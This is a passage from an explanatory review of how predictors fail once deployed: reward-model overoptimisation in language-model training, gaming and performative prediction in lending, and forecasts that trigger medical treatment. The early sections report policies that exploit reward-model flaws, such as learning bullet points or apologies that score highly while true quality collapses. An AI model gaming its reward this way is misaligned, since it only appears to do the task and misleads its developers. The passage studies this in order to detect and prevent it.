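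How low the test error must be therefore depends on the rarest answer the policy could learn to give. When answers are free text a few hundred words long, the rarest are so improbable that no achievable test error would be low enough.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Concern about this goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the small model's reward typically kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold reward rose at first and then often fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later found only a weak positive correlation between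 a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it.

In recent results, how well a benchmark score predicts performance depends heavily on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The team also used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

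This fits the theory, since best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as common. The comparison may overstate how well reinforcement learning does, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run, which leaves out any later decline.

Two other studies also found weak links between benchmark scores and training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward, as estimated by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, language models that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. The judges' scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. When each judge was used to train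 a policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain the difference. A judge may choose the correct reply to an upset user because it has bullet points rather than because it is kind, and a policy trained on that judge learns to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices by the judge that led to the collapse came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for the other judge. When a choice counted as correct only if its reasons also matched, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose from between 0.22 and 0.38 to between 0.92 and 0.96. This result rests on a handful of reward models, several of them trained to give matching reasons. On one benchmark, their accuracies without the check on reasons all lay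 between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, though some barely matter in training and some help. In the simplest version of the theory of Shang and colleagues, training raises an answer's log-weight at a rate of

(its current probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose an excellent answer has reward 1 and probability 0.1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 10%, and all others have reward −1. The mediocre answer's weight then grows about 89 times as fast as the excellent answer's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate but produce a good policy sooner.

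They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect. This is compatible with the trick example, which involves a different amount of optimisation. The proof assumes a fixed training time, and the answers must be exponentially more improbable as that time increases. In their experiments, a version of accuracy that ignores some of the harmless mistakes usually predicted policy performance better, but the correlations were still below 0.4.

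A reward model can also be accurate but give the policy little to learn from. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did very well on a fixed test. During training, however, it gave nearly the same reward to all four answers in each group the researchers inspected. The training method relies on differences in reward within a group, so these rewards provided little signal. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy. The researchers inspected only eight groups per judge, but this explanation is plausible.

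Benchmarks predict performance better when they resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while scores on a cultural awareness benchmark, which was closer to the intended use, explained over 60%.

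*PoEM* (2026) uses existing policies instead of a benchmark. It combines policies trained on other reward models to predict the policy a new reward model would produce. For one leading reward model, on 325 of 347 prompts, a combination based on five smaller related models was closer to the real policy than a second training run was. The five models were trained on the same preference data, and a mixture of their rewards explained 87% of the variation in the new model's rewards. For nine less closely related models, the figure was 55%, so the method probably works best for reward models that resemble earlier ones.

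The evidence supports using benchmark scores to discard bad reward models and to choose one for best-of-n sampling with a modest n, but not using them to choose between two decent reward models for reinforcement learning.

### Staying close, stopping early and labelling again

One remedy is to keep the selected inputs near the recorded ones. Huang and colleagues propose sampling answers with a density ratio of

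max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the predicted reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The top-rated answer gets more probability than the next one, but not all of it. In the trick example, β = 0.01 makes tricks at most about 14 times as common. Average quality is then about 0.94, as good as the best choice of n in the table, and it stays there however many further answers the developer samples.

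With the right β, the shortfall is at most of order sqrt(C · ε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. On some problems, the shortfall of best-of-n is at least of order ε^(2/3), even with the best n. In tests on school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the cautious method did not fall. But any such method will miss good answers that the original model almost never gives, which is the same tradeoff the protein engineers faced.

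Another remedy is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward. In practice, the right moment is hard to identify from the reward alone, which kept rising for both judges that Lai and colleagues compared. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a "gold" rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had produced a policy rated 542. The better judge therefore depends on when the developer stops, and identifying the right time to stop requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't being trained on.

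Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report such a check in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small model on mathematics problems using their company's reward model, which had no access to the correct answers, and used the answer key only for monitoring. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key itself. On the small model's own answers, the reward model's predicted probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, about half the error of a standard judge built on the same language model, and the gap between reward and actual correctness stayed stable. The run was short, however, and when they trained only on problems the original model mostly failed, the reward model overestimated accuracy, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when 17% were.

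The most direct remedy is to collect new labels for the selected inputs. The laboratory can make its winning molecule and measure it, and the new measurement isn't biased upward because its error played no part in the selection. Labels on selected inputs are also much more informative than labels on random ones. In the trick example at n = 1,000, ten chosen answers would contain about six tricks, while a developer would need to check about 1,000 random answers to find one.

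The developer can then retrain the reward model on the new labels and optimise again. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift towards repeated retraining, including methods that pick the most informative comparisons to label. It adds that combining several reward models helps but leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead updates the reward model during training using the policy's internal states. In its case study, the original reward model had learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy's internal states looked different when it was exploiting such a flaw. This method could make known flaws harder to exploit, but internal states contain no new human judgments about the answers.

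New labels also cover only the states the current policy visited. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues took reward models learned alongside one policy and used them to train new policies from scratch. In some of these experiments, the new policies failed. A reward model that works well for the policy it was trained with may still need new labels before anyone uses it to train another.

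## When people change their inputs in response to the predictor

A policy trained on a reward model learns to produce whatever gets a high score. People do something similar when a score decides whether they get a loan or a job. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which an institution sets a classifier, and each person then changes their inputs if the better result is worth the effort or expense. The paper uses "gaming" for tactics that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. Some people try to look worse off than they are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms so that a hospital's model will flag them for extra follow-up care.

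### Gaming and improvement

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose savings balance is above a threshold. Of 700 applicants, 600 pass, and 90% of them repay. The other 100 are just below the threshold, and 60% of them would repay if approved. These 100 find out where the threshold is and raise their balances above it, so all 700 pass.

If the 100 borrowed from relatives for a day to raise their recorded balance, they still repay 60% of the time, so the lender gets back 540 + 60 = 600 of its 700 loans, or 85.7%. If they instead learned to budget, and this raised both their savings and their chance of repaying to the level of the others, the lender gets back 630 loans and the repayment rate stays at 90%.

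The lender sees the same balances in both cases and can't tell the cases apart until repayments come in. Improvement here causes only covariate shift, because an applicant with a passing balance still has a 90% chance of repaying. Gaming changes that chance, so reweighting the old records would give the wrong answer.

Manipulating inputs doesn't always hurt predictions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that if everyone finds manipulation equally easy, all the inputs shift by the same amount and the predictor can subtract that shift. Manipulation can even improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the ones a lender wants as borrowers.

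### The distribution a predictor brings about

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general framework for predictors that change their own data. Let θ be a predictor's parameters, such as the weights in a regression. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that predictor. The performative risk is the predictor's risk under this distribution:

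PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)],

where z = (x, y) is one case. The parameters appear twice because changing them changes both the forecasts and the data. The historical score estimates R_P(θ) instead, with P fixed.

The framework assumes that deploying the same predictor always results in the same distribution. This would not hold if applicants took a few years to work out a lender's rule.

The gap between the two risks depends on how far the data move. Think of P as a pile of earth in which each grain is a case, and D(θ) as a pile of a different shape. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that the grains have to travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose also that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, meaning that moving a case by a distance d changes its loss by at most L·d. Now pair each old case z with the new case z′ where its grain ends up under the cheapest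 plan. Then

|PR(θ) − R_P(θ)| = |E[ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z; θ)]| ≤ L · E‖z′ − z‖ = L · W₁(D(θ), P).

For example, if a tenth of applicants move their inputs by 2 units and L is 0.5, the historical risk is off by at most 0.1. Unlike the density-ratio bounds, this bound can stay small when people move to inputs absent from the record, as long as those inputs are close to recorded ones.

But the developer can't measure W₁ before release. The bound also doesn't cover the lender's approval errors, because an applicant just below the threshold can flip the decision by changing their inputs slightly, so no finite L exists.

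### When retraining settles down

The usual response to a shift is to retrain. Perdomo and colleagues study a simple version: deploy a predictor, wait for people to react, fit the best predictor for the new data, and repeat. They assume that similar predictors bring about similar distributions, with

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Let γ be the loss's minimum curvature in the parameters, and β the maximum rate at which its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, a predictor that is already the best one for the data it produces. With εβ/γ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point about a thousandfold.

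Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, retold here as traffic, drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam. A forecast of 0% causes a jam, so the app retrains to 100%. The road then stays clear, so the app goes back to 0%, and the cycle repeats. The squared error is 1 every time. A constant forecast of 50% would have an error of 0.25, but retraining doesn't reach it.

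A stable point also need not be the best predictor. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, turn another of Perdomo's examples into a loan problem. A bank has two types of applicant, x = 1 and x = −1, and forecasts that they will repay with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so the forecasts partly fulfil themselves. With μ = ε = 0.2 and records from before the bank made any forecasts, the squared errors are:

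| Predictor | θ | Recorded risk | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the record | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable point, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The recorded scores rank the three predictors in the reverse order of their performance after deployment. Retraining moves from the predictor in the first row to the one in the second and stops there, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. The optimum performs better because its bolder forecasts make repayment more predictable. Those forecasts hurt the riskier applicants, whose chance of repaying falls from 30% to 23%.

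Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters of stable and optimal predictors differ by at most 2Lε/γ, so the distinction matters little when people barely react. When people react strongly, the optimum can be hard to find. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which a developer can compute it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can check whether a predictor is stable using only data from that predictor's deployment, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other predictor would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

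People also react to the predictor they think the bank uses, which may not be the one it really uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that an institution can lower its risk by publishing one model and using another. In the loan example, the bank could publish θ = 0.5, which forecasts certain repayment for one type and certain default for the other, but use θ = 0.3. Its risk would then be 0.16, lower than with any predictor it could use openly.

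Retraining can also be slow. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case, chosen to show how standard methods fail, in which the most informative of three behaviours is also the easiest to fake. They compared ordinary regression, retrained on the data from all earlier rounds, with a rule that anticipates manipulation:

| Rule | Squared error without manipulation | Squared error with manipulation |
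|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Anticipates manipulation | 9.2 | 1.94 |

Retraining on only the latest round made the rule switch between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour without ever settling. The anticipating rule needs to know how costly each behaviour is to fake. When costs were set at twice their correct values and interactions between behaviours were ignored, its error was 10.8, much worse than 1.94 but far better than the first two attempts at regression.

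### Why telling gaming from improvement takes causal knowledge

The lender wants a rule that encourages people to improve. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement due to a predictor as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. In its main example, a software company scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. They won't if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, and the company may be unable to tell from its records which is true.

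They prove that anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement can also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know that two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but not which one causes the other. We treat B as the outcome, let people change A freely but nothing else, and ask the designer for a predictor that makes B go up. If the designer finds one, A causes B. If the designer correctly reports that none exists, B causes A. Repeating this for every link gives all the directions. Observational data alone generally can't determine them, so the designer must have used other causal knowledge.

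The proof assumes that for every cause, some change to it raises the average value of what it affects. This can fail, for instance if a cause affects only the spread of the outcome. Miller, Milli and Hardt also stress that they haven't shown the problem to be computationally hard. An experiment can supply the missing knowledge, and so can applicants' responses to the predictor. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses such responses to find out which features affect the outcome. Other methods assume part of this knowledge. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some treat the published classifiers as instruments, meaning outside influences on the inputs that reveal the inputs' causal effect, but they do so only for regression.

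A rule that uses a non-causal input can still encourage real improvement, so dropping all such inputs isn't a reliable way to deal with gaming. In another of Miller, Milli and Hardt's examples, a skill x determines job performance y, which in turn affects a test result z. The employer looks only at z, which has no effect on performance. If raising x and z together is easier than raising z alone, applicants will work on the skill and their performance will improve. Whether a rule leads to gaming therefore depends on how hard each change is for people as well as on what causes what.

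### What happened in Kenya

Governments have seen people respond to rules like these. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for programme eligibility, manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

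In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report the most direct test of a predictor built to withstand manipulation, a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded calls, texts and app use, and they paid participants based on that data. The app imitated digital lenders that use phone data to set credit limits.

According to the study's online appendix (2026), the researchers gave every participant a random challenge each week. In control weeks, people got a flat payment for doing nothing special. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening, and the responses showed how hard that behaviour was to change. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person paid β per action then does β/c more of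 them, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. Based on their estimates of c, an extra cent per action would get a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, make two more calls, or receive one more call.

The team then built rules to predict traits such as income and intelligence from phone use. Some were standard LASSO regressions, which keep only a few inputs. The others were "strategy-robust" rules, fitted to predict well after people had changed their behaviour in response to the rule. In the final phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the formula and could use sliders to see how much they would earn by behaving differently.

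Showing people the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the strategy-robust rules 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rules were also more accurate on average across the experiment.

The appendix includes predicted errors for the income rules, calculated from the estimated model of behaviour:

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
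|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Robust, with costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

A developer who compared the rules with the formula hidden would choose the standard one by a margin of one cent. The survey only asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments, but it gave about four fifths of the predicted benefit. This is encouraging for developers who can't run an experiment with 1,557 people first.

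This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can work with real people, but every response in this setting was gaming, because sending texts doesn't make anyone richer or more intelligent. A real lender would also have to predict improvement, which the model leaves out. The researchers also invited people to manipulate the app, made no loans, and compared only linear rules.

### Changing a population while learning from it

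Developers often try a predictor on some users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) asks what developers can learn from such a trial if the users react. Suppose m of the n people in the sample change their data in each round, and no two possible cases are more than a distance D apart. One round then moves the sample by a Wasserstein distance of at most (m/n)·D.

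Retraining passes this movement on to the next predictor. After T rounds of training on the same people, the team's bound on excess risk in a population that hasn't reacted has three parts. Two of them come from the limited sample size and the richness of the model class, and they shrink as n grows. In its simplest form, the third is

L · a · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−2)) · (m/n) · D, with k = ε(1 + a),

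where a limits how strongly the fitted parameters respond to changes in the data. The sum is zero at T = 1, before any retraining. If k is above 1, it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The third part of the bound shrinks with more data only if the share of people who react also shrinks. Rodemann and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. For example, an employment office that uses risk forecasts to place more clients in training changes more of the data it learns from, and so gets a weaker guarantee for new clients. A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean more error, since the actual error may be well below the bound.

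The team also bounds the error when the wider population reacts too. In the worst case, people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population makes them wrong. For example, test users of a navigation app in San Francisco might follow its forecasts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area act in ways that make the forecasts wrong. The app would look excellent in the trial and fail on release. The team limits how much the population can react by estimating the share of people who will react from the share in the sample. This works if the sample is random, but drivers from one city may not be a random sample of the wider population.

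Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's risk would exceed its training error by at most 0.30 in logistic loss, and 0.29 of that bound came from the reaction term. The bound is informative but loose, since forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. The researchers call the exercise a "mere illustration" because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. The 1,816 people's features may have changed for reasons unrelated to any forecast.

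They also conclude that the original model has a tighter guarantee than any retrained version, and that developers should use the sample's reactions mainly to estimate how many people will react. But a model with a tighter guarantee can still have a higher error. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the original regression had an error of 3,961, and repeated retraining eventually brought the error below 2.

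Researchers have tested very little of this theory on deployed systems. Perdomo and colleagues started from 18,357 real credit records but used a formula to generate the applicants' reactions. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the simulated applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier work that built a rule to anticipate manipulation and then tested it on people who were actually manipulating it. Their experiment measured how people responded to payments from a research app. None of the three teams measured ε or the Wasserstein distance for a predictor that a lender or public agency was using, so a developer who wants to apply the bounds still has to guess how strongly people will react.

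## When predictions trigger treatment

A forecast can change an outcome even if nobody tries to influence the forecast. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack if untreated. Their doctors respond to the forecasts by prescribing a drug that halves the risk, so about 20 patients have a heart attack instead of 40. A model is calibrated if 40% of patients with a 40% forecast have the outcome, and likewise for every other forecast. This model therefore looks badly calibrated on the hospital's records, even though its forecasts were correct for untreated patients.

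The squared error instead falls, from 0.24 without the drug to 0.20 with it, because rarer events are easier to forecast. The excess risk, however, rises from zero to 0.04. The 0.20 is the model's performative risk. But the doctors want to know what would happen without the drug, and the new records don't show that.

The records are also consistent with a true risk that was always 20% and a drug that does nothing. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) explains when the gap between predicted and observed outcomes can be attributed to treatment. The main condition is that the model predicts well for the kind of patients who got the treatment. The hospital has to establish this from other data.

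Retraining on the new records can undo the benefit. The retrained model gives the same patients a 20% risk, so if doctors prescribe the drug only above 30%, they stop prescribing it and the heart attacks return. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates a similar case. Risks range from about 38% to 62%, and doctors treat everyone with a forecast above 50%, which eliminates their risk. By the paper's formula, this lowers the average risk from 50% to 22%. (The paper reports about 3%, which would require a much steeper risk curve.) A model retrained on the results gives nobody a forecast above 50%, so doctors treat nobody and the average risk returns to 50%.

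### A better AUC with worse outcomes

Clinical researchers report calibration less often than discrimination, which they usually measure by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random patient who had the outcome got a higher forecast than a random patient who didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast doesn't change the AUC, so it might seem a safer measure than calibration when treatment lowers everyone's risk.

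But usually only some patients are treated. Suppose we add 100 patients who have a correct forecast of 10% and don't get the drug. Without any treatment, the AUC for all 200 patients would be 0.70. Treating the high-risk patients the model identified prevents 20 heart attacks, but it also lowers the AUC to 0.60, because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the opposite case. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest, using a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws the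 treatment from the patients it helps. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. A model is both if, for example, twenty more patients die after deployment and the AUC rises.

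They work out, for a simple setting, when a change in AUC indicates harm. The model uses one yes/no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only the group with the higher forecast.

| Forecast outcome | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
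| Desirable, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a higher AUC means that this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's. In the radiotherapy example in the first row, the group that lost treatment already had worse survival, so a wider gap means more deaths. In the heart drug example in the last row, a falling AUC means better outcomes.

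If the outcome is desirable and treatment helps both groups, the AUC always rises or stays level after deployment, whether using the model means that people who needed treatment lose it or that people who had none receive it.

These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on historical data. External validation, which tests a model on patients from another hospital or period, therefore doesn't rule out harm. Records from a second hospital that gave everyone radiotherapy would confirm the survival rates of 70% and 50%, but they wouldn't show how patients with fast-growing tumours fare without it. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, and these cases didn't require extreme treatment effects.

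A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has provably made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes it does not affect. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the change, because the model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. But sicker patients or a change in other care could produce the same gap.

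The team therefore recommends a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. They offer the table only for checking whether a model already deployed without such a trial is causing harm. Even a trial's results depend on how clinicians use the model, as well as on the model itself. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a recommendation, or may plan a treatment that the patient never receives, so the same model and threshold can lead to different outcomes in different places.

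### Forecasting the risk under a stated treatment

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the heart drug wants to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Prediction under interventions means estimating one or both of these risks. In Pearl's notation, the target is P(y = 1 | x, do(a)), where x is what the doctor knows about the patient and a is the treatment.

Most clinical models instead estimate the risk under current care. If doctors gave the drug to three quarters of the patients whose untreated risk is 40%, a model trained on their records predicts a risk of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25% for such patients. The doctor needs the two separate risks, 20% with the drug and 40% without it.

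*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual ways of handling past treatment don't fix this. One is to make treatment an input, as PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, does with blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing the input to "no medication" lowers the forecast to 11%. That isn't a reason for her to stop taking it, because people on the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and isn't an input to the model.

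Training only on untreated people gives about the same 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. Training only on treated people has the same kind of problem. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a form of life support, found 58 studies. All of them included only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Ignoring treatment can be dangerous too. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying and could stay at home. The models classified patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home would have deprived them of that care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder version of this problem, because its developers ignored statins that people started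 taking during the ten-year follow-up.

### Scoring a model as if nobody had been treated

Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's untreated performance from ordinary records. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, use inverse-probability weighting. Let a = 0 mean no treatment, and let x include everything recorded about the patient, whether or not the model f uses it. The squared error if nobody had been treated is

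R₀(f) = E[ 1(a = 0) · (y − f(x))² / P(a = 0 | x) ],

where 1(a = 0) is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for the rest. Each untreated patient stands in for similar patients who got treatment. If only a quarter of such patients went untreated, each one counts four times.

Suppose that doctors, without seeing the forecasts, give the heart drug to 75 of the 100 high-risk patients and 25 of the 100 low-risk ones:

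| Patients | Untreated | Weight | Squared error if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (40%) | 25 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Low risk (10%) | 75 | 1.33 | 0.09 |

The plain average over untreated patients is 0.128, which is too low because most of them are low-risk. The correct value is the weighted average over all 200 patients, (25 × 4 × 0.24 + 75 × 1.33 × 0.09) / 200 = 0.165.

The method needs three assumptions, none of which requires the forecasts to be accurate. Consistency means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one they would have had under a policy of treating nobody. Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same x, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it, so the records must include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.

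The weights also have to be right, and in practice researchers estimate them. Boyer and colleagues therefore give a "doubly robust" version that adds a model of the expected loss at each x. It converges to the correct answer if either the weights or the loss model is right.

In one of their simulations, they fitted a regression in the ordinary way and again with extra weight on the kinds of people who rarely went untreated. The average squared errors were:

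| Fitting method | Ordinary score | Weighted score | True error if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Weighted | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer who used the ordinary score would choose the wrong model.

They also compared two models of heart disease and stroke in 4,149 American adults, some of whom started statins during follow-up. The conventional model had a slightly lower ordinary squared error, 0.069 against 0.072. The weighted model had a slightly lower doubly robust estimate of error for a population without statins, 0.087 against 0.090. These differences are small compared with the standard errors of 0.003 to 0.006. The plain weighted estimates were higher, at 0.099 and 0.109. As Boyer and colleagues acknowledge, the doubly robust and plain weighted estimates should agree if their assumptions hold, so at least one of the supporting models is probably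 wrong.

### Why a fixed threshold defeats the weights

Now suppose the hospital gives the drug to everyone with a forecast above 30%. All 100 high-risk patients get it, so P(a = 0 | x) is zero for them and no untreated patient can represent them. The formula still gives a result, but it is 100 × 0.09 / 200 = 0.045 instead of 0.165, because the sum omits the high-risk patients. The AUC among untreated patients is 0.5, since they all have the same forecast.

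The high-risk patients' untreated risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the model's untreated squared error could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.225, and the untreated heart attack rate anywhere from 5% to 55%. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. The bound on the clinic's infection rate is of the same kind, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives it for treatment choices in general.

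Some researchers use outside knowledge to estimate the outcomes that treatment hides. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates how long patients would have gone without an event if untreated, by adjusting their hazard (the rate of events over time) after they start statins. It then scores the model in the usual way, so an error in the assumed effect of statins carries over to the score. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, 2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to neurological patients whose treatment made the relevant outcome impossible to observe. Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes sometimes gave substantially different probabilities for the patients with unknown outcomes.

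A randomised untreated group is more reliable. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, P(a = 0 | x) is one half for every patient, and doctors' unrecorded reasons don't affect the choice. The untreated half then has the same mix of patients as the whole, so its ordinary score is an unbiased estimate of untreated performance. However, some high-risk patients go without a drug that may help them.

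### Using the treated half of a trial

Scoring a model only on a trial's control group ignores the treated patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2026) examines how to include them. The simplest method, averaging the two groups' AUCs weighted by group size, can select the wrong model.

Suppose a hospital phones patients after discharge to prevent readmissions, and its patients fall into three groups of equal size. Isolated patients have a 40% risk of readmission without a call and 10% with one. Frail patients have a 30% risk with or without a call, and everyone else has a 10% risk either way. Model A ranks isolated patients highest and frail patients next, while model B swaps those two groups.

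| Model | AUC without calls | AUC with calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Model A is better at identifying patients who would be at risk without a call, but Model B has the better average score because the calls work on the patients A ranks highest.

Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error. Let π be the share of patients treated, μ₀ and μ₁ the outcome rates without and with treatment, and σ the covariance between a patient's rank under the model (from 0 to 1) and the change in risk that treatment causes. Then

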